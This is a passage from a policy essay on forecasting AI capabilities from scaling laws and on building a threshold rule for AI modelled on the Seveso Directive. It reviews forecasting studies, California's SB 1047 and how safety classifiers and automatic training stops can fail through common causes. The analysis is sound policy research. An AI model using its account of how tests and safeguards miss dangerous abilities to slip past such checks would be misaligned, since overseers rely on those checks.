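*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) gives the most pessimistic evidence on predicting task scores. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear pattern or had no trend.

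Small changes in method also affected the trend in scores. On one test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used some of the same training data. Lourie and colleagues reanalysed other people's experiments, and they accept that better techniques may overcome some of these problems.

Five months later, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reported much better forecasts. This team at Apple ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had often forecast loss from computation and then task scores from loss, which adds the errors of the second step to those of the first. The Apple team went straight from computation to accuracy:

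−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the accuracy, adjusted for guessing where the test is multiple-choice, and C is the training computation. The team fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and forecast the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across twelve tests, the forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The error was 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

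These results are impressive, but they cover tests that the smaller models could already partly do. When fitting the formula, Krajewski and colleagues left out any run that scored within five points of random guessing, because such scores were too noisy. This was statistically reasonable, but it means the method can forecast an ability's growth only after the ability has appeared. The largest runs also used about 4 × 10²² operations, about 1/2,500 of the 10²⁶ in California's law.

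Forecasts can reach further than a factor of seven. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers used models trained with less computation to forecast how often the model trained with the most would solve problems. The forecasts were useful as long as the largest of the lower-computation models had at least about a hundredth of the target model's computation. Forecasting whether the target model would succeed at least once in 10,000 attempts required about a thirtieth. The second figure is probably more relevant to misuse, since an attacker who can check the results may need only one success.

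Developers can also use early training results to forecast a model's scores at the end of a training run. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, a paper from 2026, uses the first 80,000 steps of a model's training to predict its scores after 1.4 million. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, a forecast based on loss had a typical error of 9 percentage points, while one based on a measure built around expert examples of the task had an error of 0.3 points. The researchers could build that measure because they knew which task they wanted to forecast.

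Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when models would learn *induction* during training, meaning the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier. Howe trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their random seeds and watched for an internal mechanism that earlier research had linked to induction. The mechanism typically formed 975 steps before the ability appeared, a lead of about 15% of the run. In most cases Howe could then predict the ability's arrival to within a 300-step window, including in 19 of 20 new runs with a different model width or language. Tracking the loss typically gave only 50 steps' warning, by which time the ability was already appearing.

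Howe also built an artificial language in which the mechanism was useful for another purpose. There, it formed in all ten runs where induction was impossible, so the warning was false every time. Adding a second signal, from the model's behaviour, removed the false alarms.

This is the closest anyone has come to a warning of a new ability, but it works only when both the ability and its precursor are already known, and Howe tested the forecasts only in very small models. A chemist looking for dioxin in an overheated sample also has the advantage of knowing what to look for.

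### Dangerous abilities and rare failures

Most of these tests measure ordinary skills such as arithmetic and general knowledge. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) covers abilities closer to those that worry regulators, with forecasts for Cybench, which tests cybersecurity skills, and RE-Bench, which tests AI research. It also includes forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

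"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" first compared six forecasting methods on 38 existing models, using older models to predict the scores of newer ones. The best method used a model's release date to estimate its general ability, then used that estimate to predict its test score. Its typical error for leading models was about 8 percentage points, compared with about 12 for predicting the score directly from training computation. Release date probably did better because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. However, it tracks the industry's progress rather than a particular model's, so a developer who finds a better training method early could be well ahead of the forecast.

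"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that in January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the software tasks in SWE-Bench Verified and 66% of the cybersecurity tasks in Cybench. Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-Bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast for that test was quite good. It helped that the test already existed and that models could already solve part of it.

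Rare failures are harder to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports forecasts for eleven models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. Researchers measured how likely each model was to fail on 44 prompts, then used the results to estimate the highest failure probability it would show across a larger number of prompts. For every model, the estimate was too low for at least some of the larger prompt counts. At the prompt count where each model's forecast was worst, the typical underestimate ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of 246, depending on the model. The usual error would be smaller. Larger models were not consistently easier to forecast. Underestimates are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is, and a company that tests a few dozen prompts before releasing a model to millions of people has a similar problem.

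Other researchers have tried to forecast bad behaviour from training data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether particular datasets would cause particular failures in 17 models. Leading AI models did poorly when asked these questions directly. Chen and colleagues think many such failures are predictable before fine-tuning, although forecasts are not yet reliable enough to guide the choice of training data. They studied what models tend to do, and a model may be able to do something dangerous without tending to do it.

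None of these researchers forecast whether a planned model could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold that has caused companies the most difficulty. Tests of that ability have given ambiguous results even after training, so a developer would have trouble checking such a forecast.

### Gains after training

A finished model's abilities also depend on how people use it. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple *scaffold*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and it solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified. The same model solved 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use it. The difference of about 29 points is several times larger than the error of a good forecast.

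Companies can also train a model further after pretraining. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and later training as letting it use that knowledge. Lorica attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to later training. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that reasoning step by step before answering does not lower a model's perplexity, which is calculated from its loss. A forecast of loss therefore leaves out one of the main improvements of recent years.

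In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress in AI capabilities happens outside pretraining, using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, meaning that they predict text equally well, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) did not come from better text prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, a developer with a perfect forecast of loss would still fail to foresee about half of each year's improvement.

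These gains are also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time companies introduced reasoning models. The fourth, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not focused their later training on tasks of that kind. An outsider who doesn't know what a company is training its models to do will therefore find it hard to predict which abilities will improve next.

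### When the trend changes

Forecasts based on past trends were often inaccurate in 2026. Cotra and Denain calculated from 13 models that OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times as fast as before in February.

A straight line fitted to the years up to 2025 would have predicted a further fall of less than 0.02 between February and November. The new trend implies a fall of almost 0.12. The error of 0.10 is larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which was about 0.08.

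The cause of the change is less clear, as is whether it will last. gw (2026) argues in a LessWrong post, *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then caught up all at once. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, much of the acceleration was a single correction, and extrapolating from the new trend would be as risky as extrapolating from the old one was. But OpenAI thinks another burst of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027, which could break the trend again.

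The measurement also has weaknesses. OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text taken from its own code, and recent models train more heavily on code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact, although Mowshowitz doubts this. Ivanov, however, found that using code instead of ordinary web text made little difference to the results for downloadable models.

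METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it would take a human expert, and tracks the longest tasks that AI models can complete about half the time. *METR time horizons now 10x year* discusses a cut in the estimated doubling time for the length of these tasks from about seven months to about three and a half, which raises yearly growth from about 3.3-fold to about 11-fold. Ajeya Cotra made forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, and a month later wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that those for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

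*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's November estimate that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It adds that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

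The break in the trend mainly discredits forecasts that extrapolate from the past rate of progress. A developer who forecasts a model's loss from smaller versions of the same design does not need to assume that progress will continue at last year's rate. OpenAI may have known quite well what loss its 2026 models would reach, while everyone outside was extrapolating from a trend that no longer held. But if AI is now speeding up research, developers will also change their designs more often, and a curve fitted to the old design may not hold for the new one.

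### How far ahead developers can see

A developer can forecast an ability best when a test for it exists and smaller models of the same design have begun to pass it. On ordinary tests, the forecast is then accurate to within a few percentage points for a training run several times larger, and can be useful for a run up to about a hundred times larger. Some skills in cybersecurity and AI research may meet these conditions, since tests like Cybench and RE-Bench exist and models can already do part of them. Industry-wide forecasts made a year ahead on known tests have been reasonably accurate when the trend held.

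If no smaller model has shown an ability, a developer can at most name it in advance, test for it often during training, and leave a margin for what the tests miss. The tests might then give warning partway through a training run. If nobody has thought of the ability, the developer can't test for it or watch for precursors, and may first learn of it from users.

Some useful abilities have been discovered only after a model's release. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues tested a large model that OpenAI had already released on a set of arithmetic problems, and its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% when they added the words "Let's think step by step" to the problems. The model could have solved most of them when it was released, but anyone who had tested it in the ordinary way would have concluded that it could not.

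## Writing an equivalent rule for AI capabilities and testing it

A law could make developers count a dangerous capability before a model has it, much as Article 3(12) makes a chemical operator count chlorine that only an accident would produce. Nobody seems to have based such a proposal on Seveso's quantity rules, although writers on AI have borrowed other ideas from the control of dangerous chemicals.

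*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and refers to industrial regimes including COMAH, Britain's version of the Seveso rules. Its proposal resembles the upper-tier safety report, which an operator writes only after the tier has been determined separately. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) draws on several industries, including chemical processing, and calls computation a very imperfect proxy for risk and capability an imperfect one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) draws on the bans on chemical weapons, which treat some risks as intolerable whatever the safeguards. Seveso, by contrast, permits nearly everything and varies the duties. The draft AI rule therefore has to start from the Directive's wording.

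### Replacing each part of Article 3(12)

Seveso counts substances across a whole establishment, so an operator can't avoid the rules by spreading them among buildings. For AI, the unit could be a model, a training run or a company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large developers, not particular models or their uses. That suits duties such as security, which concern the whole company. But a company may have one dangerous model and twenty harmless ones, and a tier has to depend on something countable. A reasonable compromise is to put the duties on the developer, as Seveso puts them on the operator, and to count capabilities across a *model family*, meaning one pretrained model with every version and tool that the developer builds on it. A developer then couldn't stay in a lower tier by splitting the training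 into stages.

In the AI rule, training replaces the industrial process, and it includes later fine-tuning and the addition of tools. The rule has to drop the "loss of control" condition, because an unexpected ability can appear in a run that goes exactly to plan. This stays fairly close to the precedent, because the Seveso Directive also makes operators count the "anticipated presence" of a substance, which needs no accident, and its definition of a dangerous substance includes by-products. An unplanned capability is a bit like a by-product of normal operation that nobody has analysed yet.

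The objection still has some force. A chemical operator can try to prevent a runaway reaction without giving up the product, but a developer wants training to succeed, and the skill that makes a model good at repairing software may also make it good at attacking software. The rule would also apply to every large training run, whereas generated substances change the tier of relatively few chemical sites.

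The law needs a list of dangerous capabilities in place of the generated substance, with named entries and broader categories as in Annex I. The four risks in the EU's code of practice could serve as categories.

Quantity is the hardest part of the Seveso rule to replace. A threshold score on an agreed test is the obvious substitute, but companies have mostly not set one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic 25% on defining its thresholds in numbers. Only one threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, was quantitative, and Anthropic did not indicate how it would measure the acceleration.

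A score also differs from a tonnage in that it measures how potent an ability is, so it is closer to toxicity than to weight. The nearest equivalent of tonnes would be the number of copies running or of people using them, and Recital 110 of the EU AI Act treats risk as rising with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. But a developer can start thousands of copies in a day, and a thief needs only one, so a low number before release gives little assurance that the model is safe.

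Finally, a capability should count as foreseeable if a competent researcher with access to the developer's results from smaller models would foresee it. Those results are usually secret, and even an expert would struggle to judge what is foreseeable without them. The developer would file its forecast before training, and an outside reviewer with the same access would check it.

Put together, the rule might read:

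> A dangerous capability counts as present in a model family if tests have shown it at or above the threshold score, if the developer expects it to reach that score, or if it is reasonable to foresee that it may do so during training or later modification.

If a developer had to count a capability, the stricter duties would apply before training began. The developer would have to protect the model against theft, schedule tests during the training run and send the authority a safety report.

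Two other versions change only the test of foreseeability. One, based on KAS-43's reading of Article 3(12), would count any listed capability that the developer cannot reasonably exclude. The other, following KAS-43's use of default yields, would assign each model fixed default scores according to its size.

### California's attempt in 2024

California legislators once drafted a rule very close to the version based on exclusion, apparently without Seveso in mind. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyses the bill as it stood that March. Before training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer would have had to determine whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability. Hazardous capabilities included helping to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,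 or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without the model.

The developer also had to rule out that the model could come close to such a capability, after allowing a reasonable margin for safety and for modifications after training, including expert work by third parties. It certified the result under penalty of perjury and sent its reasons to a new state body. If it could not rule out the capability, it needed security against theft, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. A developer that made an honest mistake stayed within the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model.

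Legislators later renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" but kept the test (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). Amendments described in a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), eliminated the exemption. They would have required every developer of a covered model to write a protocol before training that gave "reasonable assurance" against producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and that named the tests the developer would rely on. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

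The exemption had the same weakness as credit for safeguards under KAS-43, because a developer could avoid the main duties by argument. It was better designed in one respect, since the developer had to show its reasoning to the authority. Without the exemption, whether a developer had duties no longer depended on a forecast. Developers therefore had no temptation to produce a convenient forecast, though they also lost one incentive to produce a good one.

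### The invented training run

A hypothetical developer plans a training run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations. The law sets a threshold of 60 out of 100 on a test of how well a model can attack computer networks. The developer uses results from smaller models to forecast a score of 52, with a 90% interval of 41 to 66, meaning a 5% chance of a score below 41 and a 5% chance of one above 66.

The chance of reaching 60 can be estimated from the interval by assuming that the upper half of the forecast follows a bell curve. The top of the interval, 66, is 14 points above the forecast, so the standard deviation is 14/1.645 = 8.5 points. A score of 60 is 8/8.5 = 0.94 standard deviations above the forecast, which gives a chance of about 17% of reaching it.

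Under the first version, the capability counts and the developer owes the stricter duties, because the rule covers what *may* arise. A developer might argue that there is nothing to count because the foreseeable score is 52, but a one-in-six chance would surely qualify under HSE's test, since it is far higher than the chance of most accidents that chemical operators have to consider.

The precautions would prove unnecessary in five cases out of six. They would still be worth taking if the harm from being unprepared were more than about six times the burden of preparing, which seems likely for a serious cyberattack capability.

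The first version gives a much less definite answer when the chance is smaller. If the forecast were 45 and the top of the interval 59, the chance of reaching 60 would be about 4%. Careful people could disagree about whether reaching 60 is then reasonable to foresee, and under HSE's approach both answers might be legitimate.

The second version must specify a level of confidence, or "reasonably exclude" is as vague as "reasonable to foresee". Suppose the law requires 95%. The top of the developer's interval would then have to be below 60, and it is 66, so the capability counts. The developer could train more small models to try to narrow the forecast. If the central figure stayed at 52, the top of the interval would have to be less than 8 points above it, instead of 14. The rule therefore creates a useful incentive for developers to pay for more evidence if they want to avoid the duties.

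The developer could also report a narrower interval. The authority would have to compare past forecasts with results and widen the intervals of developers who were wrong too often, but leading developers do few large runs, so this would take years. Even ten independent forecasts would not be enough to reliably tell an honest developer from one whose 90% intervals were right only 70% of the time. The honest developer would have about a 7% chance of missing three or more times, and the other would have about a 38% chance of missing no more than twice.

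Improvements after training also matter. If better tools are likely to add five points, the chance of reaching 60 rises from 17% to 36%. Five points may be modest, given that a better scaffold raised one model's score on a software test by about 29 points. California's bill was right to include modifications after training, though it didn't specify how large a margin to allow for them.

The third version needs an official table, which might look like this:

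| Training computation (operations) | Default score |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | 30 |
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 50 |
| More than 10²⁶ | 70 |

The invented run gets 50, so the capability does not count. If the run used just over a quarter more computation, it would get 70 and the capability would count. The table leaves out what the developer knows about its own design, including the one-in-six chance. But an auditor with the computation figure would always agree with the developer, and a small company would not have to do any forecasting research.

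*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds no clear agreement on how to count operations for different types of system, so even the computation figure could be disputed. The table would also go out of date as training methods improved. A formation rate doesn't have that problem, because the rate at which burning chlorine forms phosgene doesn't rise each year. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models would get no more than 50 in this table, including some that advanced the frontier. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats when and how to update a threshold as one of the main problems with using computation in law.

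An authority could instead base each default on the best score of any known model trained with that much computation or less, and revise it every few months. That would keep up with public progress but miss the first model to use a better method. The authority could also set the defaults very cautiously, as KAS-43 does with carbon monoxide from unknown goods. A default of 65 for the middle band would catch the invented run, but also every other run of that size, including one meant only for translating documents.

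Defaults would work better as a screen. In the draft rule, size could determine which developers have to make a forecast, and the forecast could determine whether the capability counts. The invented run would then be large enough to need a forecast and would fail the test of exclusion. The Joint Research Centre recommends a similar order for testing finished models, with the more rigorous and costly safety evaluations only for those that meet a capability threshold.

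### A capability nobody thought to test

Three months after the same model's release, users discover that it can use public data to work out how to destabilise a regional power grid. No test had measured this ability, and nobody had put it on the list.

The first version misses it because an objective standard catches only a developer who failed to look where a competent researcher would have looked, and here no competent researcher had thought of it.

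The second version either misses this capability too or covers all large models. If the developer has to exclude only listed capabilities, it had no reason to consider this one. If it has to exclude every dangerous capability, including those nobody has imagined, no developer can do so, and the test no longer distinguishes between large models.

Only the third version offers some protection. The table can't give a default score for an ability that nobody has named, but it can attach general duties to size, such as protecting the model from theft, watching how people use it and being able to withdraw it. KAS-43 similarly assigns default yields to goods of unknown composition. These duties would have made the ability easier to notice and act on after release, though they would not have revealed it beforehand. This is in effect an ordinary compute threshold, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations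 for Artificial Intelligence* notes that a threshold set above today's largest models would cover novel capabilities that are hard to predict.

After release, real-world use also provides evidence. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that on 17 July the EU's AI Office discussed with signatories of the code how information about such use could complement tests done before release. For the grid ability, this information would probably be the first evidence anyone had.

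Once someone discovers the ability, an AI law could provisionally assign it to the most analogous category, as Note 5 to Annex I does for waste. The grid ability is close to a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, so the duties for that category would apply without waiting for a new test or an amended list. California's bill used analogy for whole models. It covered a model below 10²⁶ operations if people could reasonably expect it to perform about as well on common benchmarks as a model above that threshold.

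Assignment by analogy is easier for waste than for capabilities, because an operator who has guessed the category of a drum of unknown sludge can weigh it and compare the weight with the threshold. The grid ability would have a category but no score to compare. The simplest solution is to treat a confirmed demonstration as reaching the threshold until the developer produces a test that shows otherwise. People would also disagree about which entry is most analogous. A model that talks employees into revealing passwords could belong under manipulation or cyberattacks, which might carry different duties.

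### Developers who don't look

A developer who runs no small experiments has little evidence for foreseeing a model's capabilities, and may prefer not to have it. Ignorance is no legal excuse because the standard is objective, but in practice an outsider can't easily show what the missing experiments would have revealed.

Experience in industry is not encouraging either, and suggests that a duty to foresee what might go wrong does not make people good at foreseeing it. An article in the Loss Prevention Bulletin, a process-safety journal, reviewed industrial incidents in Britain and found that operators had typically failed to foresee what might happen and plan for it. Failings in oversight were an underlying factor in every incident.

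Annex I contains a better approach in two notes that do not concern generated substances, under which missing information leads to stricter treatment. Under Note 8, an operator who does not know how much explosive an article contains must count the weight of the whole article. Under Note 7, some substances that are poisonous if swallowed count in category H2, with quantities of 50 and 200 tonnes, if nobody can classify them for inhalation or skin contact, for example because conclusive data are lacking.

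An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer without a valid forecast to assume that its model will reach the threshold. In the invented run, a developer who had done no experiments would have to count a score of 60 and meet the stricter duties, so it would gain nothing by skipping the experiments. The same presumption would apply where smaller models still score no better than chance, because the best published method cannot extrapolate from such scores. This seems right for a very large run but would be absurd for a tiny model, so the presumption would need to apply only above a minimum size.

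This default is cruder than the one in chemistry. An operator who knows nothing about yields can still use mass balance to set an upper limit, but AI training has no known equivalent. A test has a maximum score, but a model's capability can exceed what the test measures.

One reply is that Seveso already relies on rough conventions. If German experts can set a formation rate for hydrogen cyanide even though measurements vary widely, an AI authority can set a default score.

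The reply is fair, but it leaves out how often mass balance clears a site. If the invented water-treatment company keeps little enough acid on its site, it can prove with one line of arithmetic that it stays outside the Directive. A developer can't clear a large training run as easily, because no missing ingredient guarantees that an ability will not form. An AI rule would therefore cover more harmless cases than the chemical one does, or it would have to accept weaker evidence of safety.

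### Adding fractions of capability thresholds

Seveso's summation rule does not work for a model that comes close to several thresholds, because test scores cannot meaningfully be divided by their thresholds and added together.

Imagine a model that scores 45 on a biology test and 30 on a cybersecurity test, each with a threshold of 60. Both tests are multiple-choice with four options, so random guessing would score 25. A regulator could reasonably use either the raw scores or the points above guessing:

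| | Biology | Cybersecurity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 45/60 = 0.75 | 30/60 = 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Points above guessing | 20/35 = 0.57 | 5/35 = 0.14 | 0.71 |

The model is in scope on the first line and out of scope on the second, although it hasn't changed. Tonnes don't have this problem, because zero tonnes means no substance and switching to kilograms leaves every fraction the same. A statistical scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index makes differences between models more meaningful, but it has no natural zero either.

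General-purpose models also tend to have a little of every ability. With ten capabilities on the list, a model that reached only a tenth of each threshold would have a sum of 1. Every new entry would bring more models into scope, including weak ones, whereas a new entry in Annex I affects only the sites that hold the substance.

Two partial abilities may also be harmless together if each is too weak to complete its own task. Or they may be more dangerous than their sum, if moderate skill at deceiving people gets a moderately skilled hacker past the one obstacle that technical skill couldn't overcome. Seveso's summation rule similarly doesn't account for the chlorine released when bleach and acid mix.

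*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests a unit that would allow addition. For misuse, it proposes setting thresholds by *expected harm*, the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Analysts choose representative scenarios, separate the harm people would cause without AI from the additional harm AI makes possible, and use benchmark scores to estimate the quantities in a risk model. The result depends on both what the model can do and how the developer releases it.

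Expected harms can be added even if the underlying events are related, as long as no scenario is counted twice. If a law allowed $1 billion of expected additional harm a year, a model with $700 million from biology and $400 million from cyberattacks would score 1.1 and be in scope, although neither risk would be enough alone. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which connect uncertain factors through conditional probabilities and could represent an attack that becomes likely only when two abilities are present together. The paper also argues that capabilities alone give an incomplete picture of risk.

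These methods are more defensible than adding scores, but they give up the main advantage of tonnage. If each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the sum of 1.1 could be anything from 0.11 to 11. The developer would also have to do much of the work of a safety report to find out whether it had to write one. To settle a tier, it would be better to compare each capability with its own threshold and list known dangerous combinations as separate entries, leaving expected harm to the safety report.

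### Could an AI safeguard earn credit?

Under KAS-43, engineered safeguards can remove a scenario from the count. AI developers have many safeguards, but most are the wrong kind for this purpose. Classifiers that block dangerous requests, for instance, act on a model that already has the ability. They belong in the safety report and should not reduce the count, just as storing chlorine in a good tank does not reduce the quantity counted.

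Only measures that stop the capability from forming could count. One is to remove specialist material, such as work on dangerous viruses, from the training text. Like an inherently safe design, this doesn't rely on a safeguard switching on, but the model may infer the missing knowledge from what remains, and a user may supply the missing papers later. Filtering is therefore less certain than the hose that can't connect to the bleach tank, which works for a physical reason that an inspector can see.

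Another is an automatic stop, which ends the run if an interim test score passes, say, 50. It is a good counterpart to a temperature cut-out, and an inspector could check that the software halts the run. The developer might then want credit for two stops based on two different tests.

The independence that KAS-43 requires is hard to achieve. If each of two tests misses a dangerous model 10% of the time and the failures are unrelated, both miss it 1% of the time. If half of each test's failures have a common cause, such as a poor way of prompting the model, both miss it about 5% of the time. Common causes are likely because the same people usually design both tests, with the same beliefs about how to bring out an ability. The two imaginary cut-outs at ICMESA also had a common cause of failure, since both were set just below 230°C.

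For now, no AI safeguard should remove a capability from the count. An automatic stop might justify a smaller concession, such as letting a developer begin training before the authority has finished reading the safety report. Removing a capability from the count would require evidence from many runs that automatic stops work on abilities their designers did not anticipate.

### The case for acting on a forecast

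The strongest reason to adopt some form of the rule is that security against theft has to be in place before the model exists, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. If the hypothetical developer waits for the final test and the score is 63, it will have a dangerous model and perhaps months of security work still to do. A rule that counts only demonstrated capabilities would require that security too late, however accurate the tests.

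Developers who have signed the EU's code must already prepare much of the necessary information. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lets them state their forecasts of passing the next risk tier as time ranges or probability distributions, and draw on estimates produced jointly with other companies. It also requires lighter tests at "trigger points", which a developer can define by time, training computation or stage of development. But the code attaches no consequence to these forecasts. A single clause could start the next tier's duties as soon as the forecast chance of reaching it during a planned run exceeded 10%, which would include the invented run, at 17%.

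The 10% figure would be a guess. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says risk thresholds are much harder to set for AI than for other industries, because historical data is scarce, failures may be unprecedented, and the interaction of technology and society is hard to model. Without an accident record like the one behind Seveso's quantities, an AI authority would have to expect its first figures to be wrong and would need to be able to change them quickly, which Annex I does not allow.

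Lawyers may object to a rule that relies on so much judgement. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act builds uncertainty about systemic risk into the law, as a flexible but uncertain category, rather than resolving it. The same could be said of "reasonable to foresee", yet Seveso has operated with that phrase for years, though with some inconsistency between similar sites. A stated probability would reduce that problem for AI, because a reviewer who disagreed with the developer's 17% could say which assumption was wrong and what the figure should be.
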